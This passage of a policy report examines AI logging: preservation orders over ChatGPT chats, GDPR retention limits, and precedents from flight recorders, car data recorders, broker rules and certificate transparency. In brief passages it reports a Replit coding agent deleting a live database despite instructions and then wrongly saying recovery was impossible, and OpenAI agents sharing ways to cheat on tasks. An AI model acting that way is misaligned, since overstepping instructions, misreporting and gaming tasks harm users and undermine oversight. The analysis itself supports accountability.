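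Information about tools was easier to get than it will be in many other cases, because OpenAI ran the software store and could copy its contents. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the copied data didn't include those exchanges.

### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Parties sometimes dispute whether a record exists at all. In 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, mostly in punitive damages.

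The Washington Post reported that month that the car had sent a package of crash data, including video, to Tesla's servers within minutes and had then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the data. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered traces from the car's computer showing that the upload had taken place, and Tesla then found the package on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had been clumsy and had not hidden anything on purpose. The plaintiffs used the data to argue about what the car had detected before the impact.

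Whether this was concealment or poor record-keeping, the manufacturer held the only complete copy, and the plaintiffs needed a specialist to prove that it had ever existed. With a signed receipt, like those that certificate logs issue, they could have proved this much sooner. A standard could require a system to give the owner such a receipt whenever it sends a record of an accident to the manufacturer. The owner wouldn't be able to read the record, but could prove that it existed.

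### A deleted database

An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that the deletion could not be undone. He tried anyway and recovered the data. Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's apparent confession that it had panicked. The command, the time it ran and the permissions that let the agent reach a live database would be much better evidence of why the deletion was possible.

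The main fact in this account is reliable, since both sides agree on it, but the details are less so because they come largely from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

### Incidents that nobody investigates

All these cases became known because the harm was obvious or someone went looking. The Next Web reports that two researchers searching the open web in August 2026 found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. They traced the edits to OpenAI agents, which had used the site in May to share ways of cheating on tasks. The researchers needed no permission because the evidence was public. OpenAI had known about the activity for some weeks before the news came out but had not disclosed it.

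Case reports therefore over-represent events that are dramatic or leave public traces. They can show that a missing timestamp or a hidden file delayed an investigation, but not how often ordinary logs have the same faults. If the loan agent refused an applicant because of a stranger's unpaid bill, there would be no intruder to detect or public page for a researcher to find. The bank's log would look normal, and the applicant might try another lender.

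## Disputes over stored AI conversations, privacy and trade secrets

One way to address missing records is to make companies keep more of them. A US court ordered OpenAI to do this in 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The publishers say that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles for users. ChatGPT's stored conversations are the obvious place to look for such copies, but they also contain private questions from people unconnected to the case.

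### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI deleting its logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order the company to keep all of them, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI gave no clear answer, so Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to keep all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

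The next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. It also argued that it already held tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add little.

Wang's second *Order*, three days after the first, explains why the deleted chats might add a lot. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats. The surviving chats would then understate the copying, even if there were billions of them. The presiding judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June and called this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Nobody had yet compared deleted chats with kept ones to test this.

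The same effect could distort a bank's log. Suppose the loan agent refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, and half of those 400 later ask the bank to erase their data, while nobody else does. The log would show 200 refusals among 800 applicants, a rate of 25% instead of 40%.

Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang told a hearing in May that the order was not "forever" and that the data would not become public. The order lasted four and a half months. From 26 September, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume deleting new chats. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats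 from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI, citing the cost, offered 20 million. The publishers accepted this as a first step, but OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. It proposed to search the sample for chats that shared a run of words with the publishers' articles, and to hand over only those. It also offered summary data on how people had used ChatGPT.

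This would have exposed far fewer people. But a word search misses paraphrases, and the other side has to trust a search that its opponent designed and ran. The publishers dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The law firm Pearl Cohen explains that Wang thought even chats that copied nothing could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

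Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Stein relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order that restricted who could see the material. Stein also considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phones the police had tapped, because the users had disclosed their chats to OpenAI voluntarily. However, they hadn't disclosed them to a newspaper's lawyers, and deleting a name doesn't make a chat anonymous if the events it describes could only have happened to one person.

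OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which works out at over 1,200 redactions per log, and called the data "unusable". A second version arrived in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that even this version hid some of their own names and web domains, which people reading the logs needed to search for.

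The motion makes further allegations:

- OpenAI went on deleting logs after the preservation order, including more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample, and substituted others.
- It replaced another 731,402 after a processing error.
- It told the court that it couldn't readily search its logs, although it had built tools for searching chats and had already stripped identifying details from 78 million of them by June 2023.
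- It has no documentation that explains all the fields in its conversation logs.

OpenAI disputed these claims in August, saying the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Wang had already ordered the company in March to produce 88 million more chats, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as anonymous and recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied text. They may therefore contain more copying than later chats.

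### Twenty-four copies

OpenAI fought against handing over the sample but now relies on it, while the publishers who demanded it now want the court to bar OpenAI from using it. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises OpenAI's October brief, in which the company's expert reports 24 verbatim reproductions among the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000.

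The substitutions alone probably can't explain so low a number. Even if a million deleted chats had contained copies at 100 times the rate in the rest, they would have added about 120, for a total of roughly 140, or one chat in 140,000. The chats OpenAI deleted before sampling are a bigger uncertainty, and the public version of the motion redacts their share. The count also covers only verbatim copying. The publishers argue that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online, the chats most likely to draw on recent news.

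A less intrusive order could have tested the inference about deleted chats directly by requiring OpenAI to keep a random sample of ten million of them, with identifying details removed. The sample would contain about 12 verbatim copies if deleted chats resembled the rest, and about 120 if they contained copies at ten times the rate of other chats.

As of 2 November 2026, the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for the court to rule on whether it could decide the main issues without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

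### What the GDPR allows a company to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits logs in three main ways. Under its minimisation rule, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose of processing requires. Under its storage rule, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 lets people demand erasure in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs the data.

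Article 17 has exceptions for data that EU or national law requires a company to keep and for data needed in legal claims. Once the AI Act's logging duties begin, the loan applicant couldn't make the bank erase the required entries during the minimum retention period. An American court order doesn't count as EU or national law. OpenAI could have tried the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to show that keeping every European user's deleted chats was necessary. The October 2025 stipulation doesn't explain why it leaves out European data, but this difficulty is probably one reason.

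The AI Act's minimum retention period also doesn't permit a bank to log whatever it likes. Article 12 sets out the purposes of logging but specifies few of the contents, so the minimisation rule still governs how much personal data goes into each entry. "We might need it one day" is a weak justification under that rule, even though nobody can foresee every use for a log. The practical solution is to write down the question each field is meant to help answer. The bank could justify keeping the items used to produce the score of 571 because they show whether the agent used the right person's record. Data must also be "adequate", so the applicant could argue that a record with too little detail to reveal a mistaken identity breaks the same rule.

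The GDPR can even lengthen retention, because Article 18 lets a person require a company to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim. The applicant could use this to stop the bank from deleting her entries in July 2028, provided she asked in time.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of access to personal data for six months to a year. That advice covers records of who opened or changed a file and predates the AI Act, so it doesn't settle how long a bank may keep the content of an AI decision.

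Some critics want companies to collect less data. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't gather all this data. His argument is strong for casual chats but weaker for loan refusals, because the person who was refused may need the record.

### Thieves, employers and competitors

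Stored chats can leak. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz reported finding a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz alerted the company. A log of loan applications would attract thieves even more, since it puts names, debts and incomes in one place.

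Privacy disputes can also involve people who have permission to read the logs. In a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

Logs also record what staff do. To show whether a human could have stopped a refusal, the loan log should record which officer was on duty and when anyone intervened. A manager could use the same entries to rank officers by speed, or to question those who often overrule the agent. Officers who knew this might stop overruling it, which would weaken the human oversight the log was meant to document. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related conflict in *Pankki S* (2023), in which a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which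 employees had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. A loan log could follow the same rule, with a staff code in the entry and the name stored elsewhere.

Companies have more reason to exaggerate the trade secrets objection than any other. A full log of the loan agent would contain the software firm's instructions to the model and perhaps its fraud checks, which a competitor or a fraudster could use. But an investigator can read a secret without publishing it. In the OpenAI case, the publishers' experts inspected training data on laptops in one controlled room in San Francisco. The arrangement kept the data secret but was slow and fragile. The publishers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased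 the publishers' programs and search results from one machine.

European law has a simpler procedure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that considers part of this a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The software firm would therefore have to show its fraud checks to the judge, even if it could keep them from the applicant.

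### Four ways to keep less

Engineers can reduce most of these risks and still keep the log, but each method makes at least one question about the 12 January refusal harder to answer.

| Measure | Change to the loan log | What becomes harder to find out |
|---|---|---|
| References or hashes instead of content | Entry 2 points to the credit record, which sits in a restricted store | Whether many refusals have the same cause, because nobody can search the contents of all cases at once |
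| Identity apart from events | Entries say A-2093, and another system holds the name | Whether the agent confused two people, or treated one group worse than another |
| Encryption with split access | Two parties must combine their keys to read an entry | Whether something is going wrong now, because engineers must wait for the second party |
| Tiered retention | The bank deletes the full content first, then the main fields, and keeps only totals | Why one application failed, after the content has gone |

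Separating identity from events seems the safest of the four, but it works badly in the applicant's own case. She complains that the agent attributed a stranger's debt to her, so the names and dates of birth are the evidence. Wang's complaint about the redacted chats was much the same. The bank should therefore be able to reconnect a name with an entry, so the entry remains personal data under the GDPR and the applicant can still ask for a copy.

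If the credit bureau deletes its record and the bank keeps only a hash of it, the applicant can check a copy she already has against the hash, but without a copy nobody can work out what the bureau sent.

Split access uses a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The bank's software picks a random line that passes through 7 at *x* = 0, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and hands out three points on it: (1, 10) to the bank, (2, 13) to the software firm and (3, 16) to an outside trustee. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

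With these shares, a thief who broke into only the bank couldn't read the log. The bank and the firm could still open it together without the trustee, and both might prefer that nobody else open it. Requiring the trustee's share would prevent them from opening the log on their own, but the log would become unreadable if the trustee lost its share.

Encryption can also allow erasure without breaking a hash chain. If the bank encrypts each applicant's entries with a separate key, it can erase them by destroying every copy of that key. The encrypted text stays in place, so its hashes still match. A dishonest bank could destroy a key to hide a mistake, so the trustee should first confirm that the applicant asked for the erasure or that the retention period has ended.

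Tiered retention saves the most data but needs two safeguards. First, it needs a hold on deletion like the one in AESIA's guide, but one that starts automatically when someone complains and also covers the software firm's copies. Second, older entries must stay searchable. The publishers accuse OpenAI of compressing tens of billions of chats, which kept the data but made it unsearchable. OpenAI's witness estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million chats takes one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their time, not counting the work of retrieving and decompressing the chats.

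For the loan agent, the bank could sensibly keep the score, its source, the rule and the model version for as long as the applicant can sue. It would keep the full credit record encrypted, with split access, until the time for complaints had passed. After that, it could keep anonymous monthly totals of applications and refusals, so that later erasures wouldn't distort the refusal rate. The refusal letter should include the credit record's deletion date, so that the applicant knows how long she has to ask the bank to keep it.

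## How recording became ordinary practice in other industries, and the routes open to AI

A bank that managed its loan log this carefully would be doing so largely by choice, and its competitors might record much less. In some older industries, record-keeping is expected whether or not a law requires it. Airlines adopted it because of a legal mandate, carmakers partly because they needed approval before sale, and stockbrokers because of heavy fines. Companies that issue web certificates adopted it because browsers rejected unlogged certificates. Buyers and insurers can also push companies to keep records.

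### Flight recorders and protection from blame

Cockpit voice recorders came into use in 1966 and at first kept the last 30 minutes of sound. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots but may not use a recording to impose a civil penalty or to act against a pilot's licence. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and uses the recordings to find the cause.

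The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording time from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft. The best evidence for the change comes from investigations that had no recording. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and flew over two aircraft waiting there before it climbed away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 with the same problem, and at least 14 more since. Investigators lost evidence in these cases, but we can't tell from them how many accidents a longer recording would have prevented.

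A flight recorder usually keeps its evidence after a crash because the crash cuts its power. If the aircraft flies on and nobody realises until later that anything was wrong, the recorder overwrites the evidence. A mistaken loan refusal nearly always goes unnoticed at first too, so the retention period for AI logs should depend on how long people take to notice the harm.

Aviation also shows that deciding late is expensive. Fitting a new aircraft with a 25-hour recorder instead of a two-hour one adds at most about $5,200. Replacing the recorders in the 23,273 aircraft that the FAA estimates already carry one would cost $25,000 each, or about $582 million in total. The NTSB counted only 13,500 such aircraft, which would lower the total to about $338 million. It had asked for longer recordings in October 2018, but the FAA's rule came only in February 2026, after Congress had already imposed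 the requirement on new airliners. An AI provider can often change what it logs with a software update, so a long delay is harder to justify.

AI has no equivalent of the investigators or the protection. METR's team read OpenAI's transcripts by invitation and on OpenAI's terms. Under the AI Act, an authority can request a provider's logs, and nothing in the logging articles stops the authority from using those logs to fine the provider. A company that expects this has a reason to log only what the law clearly requires.

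Copying the pilots' protection directly would be a mistake, though. Cockpit recorders capture pilots' own conversation, and some opponents of the 25-hour rule feared that crews would speak less openly, which could itself cause accidents. An AI log mostly records software, so a similar rule would mainly benefit the company. The case for protecting the loan officers who oversee the agent is stronger, since fear of blame could stop them from overruling it. But the FAA's rule would not help them much, because it restricts only the regulator. Once an airline gets its recorder back, the FAA has no control over what the airline does with the recording.

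### Car recorders and approval before sale

An event data recorder in a car saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. In the US, these recorders spread without a mandate. The road safety regulator set common requirements in 2006 for carmakers that chose to fit them, and in 2019 it dropped a plan to make them compulsory because nearly all new cars already had one. The EU made them a condition of approval, for new models from 2022 and for all new cars from 2024. Requiring recorders for approval before sale is a reliable way to get them fitted, but an agreed format may be enough if manufacturers also want the data for themselves.

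In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), every vehicle must have a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. The regulation is too recent for there to be evidence of its results. In *Shaping the standard* (2026), CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, expects implementation around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

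AI standard-setters can learn from how the forum developed the rules. It endorsed voluntary guidance on data storage in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), and had binding rules a year later. Approval resembles the risk-based method in the AI logging drafts. It depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe and its monitoring after sale than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). But the forum's experts also worked on a list of specific data elements. One proposal would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Risk-based approval can evidently be combined with a short compulsory list, which weakens the argument that AI systems are too varied for any fixed fields.

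Access to the data was harder to settle. The GlobalAutoRegs record shows that in 2026 the working group was still preparing guidance on access and on what "readily accessible" means. The dispute over Tesla's crash data showed that a recorder does little for an injured person if only the manufacturer can find the file. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, warns that keeping non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

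The AI Act also requires systems to meet conditions before sale, including being able to log, but the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance, so no outsider has to look at the loan agent's log before the first bank buys the agent. Approval also works best when the product changes little afterwards, and the software firm can change the agent's language model in an afternoon.

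### Fines for unrecorded messages

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep communications about their "business as such". *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a briefing from the law firm Sidley, notes that this phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and that no one has defined it. Broker-dealers must keep these communications for three years, according to Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025).

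Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts that for many years the rule effectively covered only the more formal communications. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a series of cases against firms whose staff discussed business in text messages and on other channels the firms did not record. The SEC (2026) reports that it brought 95 cases and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per case.

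*Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a report on member surveys by SIFMA, the industry's trade association, says large firms keep 28 million communications on a typical weekday. Annual storage costs ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million per firm. Of the firms surveyed, 44% had not deleted communications they had decided they didn't need to keep. SIFMA is lobbying for looser rules and describes its surveys as small and informal, so these figures call for some caution. Its claim that large firms keep over a trillion communications a year is wrong, since 28 million a weekday comes to about seven billion. SIFMA also didn't ask whether staff had stopped using unrecorded apps, which was the purpose of the fines.

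Under new leadership, the SEC has since criticized its own campaign, writing that the cases "identified no direct investor harm" and misallocated its resources. The lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none, because the cases concerned messages that firms had failed to keep, and nobody can look for harm in a missing message. Two SEC commissioners made a fairer criticism, objecting that firms had no achievable path to compliance, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*. A single text from one employee could make a firm liable even if it had taken reasonable precautions.

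The rules remain in force. Milbank reports that when a firm challenged a charge, the court replied that "as of now, the rules say what they say". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October. By early December, the SEC did not appear to have published either.

AI has made the undefined phrase more troublesome. Neither the SEC nor FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has retention rules specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026), so firms must apply the old rules to it. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, describe how lawyers currently divide the cases:

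- A chatbot's exchange with a customer is a communication, and the firm should keep it.
- An AI output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record.
- A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be one.
- Exchanges between employees and internal chatbots or agents are disputed, and many firms accept the risk of not archiving them.

Some firms compromise by keeping internal chats in their ordinary office software for longer than usual, without adding them to the formal archive. They then still have the chats if the rules turn out to cover them.

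FINRA advises firms to do more than its rules require. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the regulator suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. FINRA also identifies the difficulty of auditing AI agents as a risk. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), by contrast, asks the SEC to exclude "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools", arguing that these are not communications between people. That is reasonable when an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email. But if an AI agent sold a client's shares, the same wording would exclude the instructions the agent received and the reasons it gave, which are the records the client would want.

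Fines can make record-keeping universal within a few years, but if the regulator hasn't specified what to record, firms will keep everything they can and resent it. A regulator that wanted to fine AI companies for missing logs should first publish the fields it expects, and give credit to firms that made a serious effort to record them. Firms may also come to want the records for their own use. InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026) reports that financial advisers who used to delete client records after the compulsory five years now have a reason to keep them longer, because they can use them in AI systems. European data protection law would often forbid this.

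### Browsers that refuse unlogged certificates

In 2011 an intruder used a Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. Certificate Transparency's public logs, whose hash trees were described earlier, grew out of the response. Google could not order certificate authorities to use these logs, but it could block their customers' websites in its browser.

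Browsers came to reject unlogged certificates in stages. In 2015, Chrome first required logging for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type. According to *Certificate Transparency*, a page in MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers, Chrome requires logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple has a similar requirement. Firefox followed on desktop computers with version 135 in February 2025. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) explains that a certificate now essentially needs two signed receipts from logs, or Firefox shows an error page. Keeler expected that website operators would not need to change anything, because a site that worked in Chrome and Safari would already comply.

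Certificate logging is the clearest success among the precedents. It spread across the web, and users saw few warnings. There was also little formal obligation to log. In *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025), a discussion among certificate specialists, Jeremy Rowley doubted that any browser's policy required it. An authority that didn't log a certificate broke no rule, but its customer's site would fail to load. According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, Chrome's policy has required authorities to log every such certificate since June 2026. If so, the written requirement came eight years after logging had become general practice.

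The system makes allowances for failure. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* (2025) explains that Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing the requirement once they are 70 days out of date, because an old browser doesn't know about newer logs and would otherwise block good sites. As a result, people who don't update their browsers lose the protection.

A credit bureau could act as a similar gatekeeper for the loan agent. The agent would write an entry for its request and send the entry's hash to a log run by an outside party, which would return a signed receipt. The agent would attach this receipt to its lookup, and the bureau would check the signature before releasing the credit record. The receipt would prove that the entry existed before the lookup. The agent might still log nothing afterwards, so the loan-system tool would have to require a receipt for the decision too.

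No large model host or tool supplier appears to require such a receipt for access. The Model Context Protocol doesn't even require agents to send a trace identifier, and some model hosts have sold a service without logs.

The reason for this is partly commercial, since a bureau that refused unlogged agents would lose lenders to a rival that accepted them. Browser makers faced the same danger, because people may abandon a browser that blocks their favourite site, but Chrome was so widely used that websites had to adapt to it. An agent's log is also harder to check than a website's certificate, which is a public document in a fixed format, because the log is confidential and its format is unfinished. Gatekeepers could start with the risky tools, such as those that release debt records or move money, and could accept any receipt that identifies the agent's operator, the time and the trace.

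### Buyers, insurers and default settings

A buyer with enough money at stake can get a supplier to change its product without waiting for a law. In June 2023 the US State Department used an access log to discover that intruders were reading its email. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. After criticism from the government, Microsoft agreed the next month to include far more logging in its standard service, even for customers who had never asked for it, and to extend the standard retention period from 90 days to 180.

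Buying rules can also fail, because an agency that doesn't keep its own logs is unlikely to inspect a supplier's. A 2021 White House memorandum required federal agencies to keep security logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. When the final deadline passed in August 2023, only three of 23 agencies had reached the required level, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

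Public buyers of AI in Europe can use the EU's model contract clauses, updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to build in automatic logging, much as Article 12 does. A city that buys a system in 2026 to assess benefit claims could therefore demand logs well before the law requires them in December 2027. The clauses are voluntary, and there is no public count of how many buyers use them. A bank could also require logs in its contract with the software firm, including items that the Act leaves out, such as the version of the lending rule and the credit bureau's original reply.

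Insurers have a different kind of influence, because they question firms before agreeing to cover them. Many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, where a user needs a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the manufacturer had misdescribed its use of this safeguard, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. If insurers also asked about AI logs, a firm's finance director would have a reason to care about them.

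In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents that it links to insurance. The scheme's requirements include logging the model's activity. But insurers can instead exclude AI claims, which leaves them no reason to ask about logs. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. There is no public evidence yet that an insurer has refused an AI claim because the log was missing, or that certified companies keep better logs than others.

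Default settings may matter more than any of these contracts, because many companies never change them. When OpenAI released its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, in March 2025, it switched tracing on by default. The kit recorded model calls and tool calls, including their contents, and sent them to OpenAI's dashboard. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that hosts models, launched with logging of model calls switched off, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the contents by default. A small firm that built the loan agent with OpenAI's kit would have had the score of 571 in its traces automatically, but OpenAI would have held them. With Bedrock or OpenTelemetry, the firm would have had to know about the setting and change it to record the score. Neither default suits a lender, which needs the contents kept in a restricted store of its own.

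### The ethical black box

In 2017 the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots that make decisions carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the device would record all relevant data, including the internal states of the part of the robot that weighs ethical choices, so that an investigator could find out why the robot had made a wrong decision. The paper leaves open which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy.

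*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) developed the design further. The box would store the robot's sensor inputs, motor commands and high-level decisions, each with a date and time, in a unit tough enough to survive an accident. Like a flight recorder, it would overwrite the oldest data. According to the paper, the recorders the box is modelled on usually hold 17 to 25 hours of data in aircraft and as little as 30 seconds in cars. A British research project called RoboTIPS followed with a draft open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022).

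In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE approved a broader standard, IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A designer can use the levels to state how much each group can learn about a system. This is close to the idea that a log is adequate only for a stated reader and question, and the groups include people whom most agent designers forget. The standard does not require anyone to reach a particular level.

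The ethical black box and the IEEE 7001 standard both seem to have had little uptake. No major law requires robots to carry the box, and the standard is voluntary. The closest equivalent to the box in ordinary use will probably be the data storage system in automated cars, which vehicle regulators developed themselves. One likely reason for the low uptake is that the robotics proposals included a design, but nobody was in a position to require it. Robots had no accident investigators of their own, no approval authority that asked for a recorder, and no gatekeeper that would reject a robot without one.

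### How closely AI resembles these cases

The flight recorder is one of the weaker comparisons for AI logs, though people who argue for them often cite it. Airlines are licensed, they fly a modest number of aircraft, and engineers agreed long ago on what the recorder should capture.

| | Cockpit voice recorders | Broker-dealer messages | Web certificates | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | Licensed operators | Registered firms | Certificate authorities and log operators | Anyone who runs an agent |
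| Agreement on the contents | High | Low since 1961 | Complete: the certificate itself | Low: the drafts leave most of it to the provider |
| Whose information it holds | Mainly the crew's | Staff's and customers' | Website owners', already public | Customers', including debts or illnesses |
| How a problem comes to light | A crash or a report | A complaint or an inspection | Anyone can search the log | Often it doesn't |

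Recording is possible even with very large numbers of machines. Cars far outnumber aircraft, yet nearly all new cars have a recorder, because each recorder saves the same few seconds in much the same form. Frequent change is a bigger difficulty. An aircraft's controls stay the same for decades, while the loan agent might gain a new tool next week. A short list of compulsory fields would still work after such changes if it covered only what every agent has.

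The flight recorder is least useful as a precedent for handling personal data. A crew of two accepts the microphone as part of the job, but a loan applicant has made no such agreement with the bank. Broker-dealers are the closest precedent here because their archives also mix staff messages with customers' affairs, and their experience mostly shows the danger of keeping too much. Certificate logs avoided this privacy problem only because certificates were already public.

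Investigators of AI failures have one advantage over air accident investigators, who cannot replace a lost recording because each accident happens only once. A loan agent that confuses people with the same name will probably do so again, at every bank that uses it. If one applicant's log entries have expired, an investigator may still find the fault in another applicant's entries, provided that the banks have kept more than a sample of their logs.

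## Who should write AI logging standards

Airlines and certificate authorities know exactly what they must record, and broker-dealers do not. For AI logs, a definition could come from standards committees, legislators and regulators, a national technical agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), open groups of engineers, or the AI companies acting together. Roughly, they compare like this:

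| Candidate | Expertise | Independence from AI companies | Speed | Openness | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and European committees | High, but short of people | Partial | Slow | Low | ISO worldwide, CEN in 34 countries |
| Legislators and regulators | Limited | High | Slow for laws, faster for guidance | High | Binding, within their own territory |
| NIST | High | High, but tied to US policy | Fast | High | Voluntary |
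| Open engineering groups | High on software, low on law | Mixed | Fast, but formats keep changing | High | Wide, if popular tools adopt the format |
| AI companies together | Highest on their own systems | None | Fast if they agree | As they choose | Their own products |

In Europe the Commission gave the job to the committees, so there is most evidence about them.

### From an early proposal to a deferred law

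The idea of a logging standard is older than the AI Act. BSI's *AI system logging*, a proposal on the British standards body's website, works from a draft of the Act dated 3 November 2022. It calls for technical formats for logs, including machine-readable schemas, and suggests an open-source library to go with them. The proposal followed consultations with AI auditors and an organisation that hoped to become an official assessor under the Act, but it mentions none with people whom an AI system might refuse a loan. Commission officials thought constant data transmission might be unnecessary and leaned towards a "blackbox" from which someone could retrieve data when needed.

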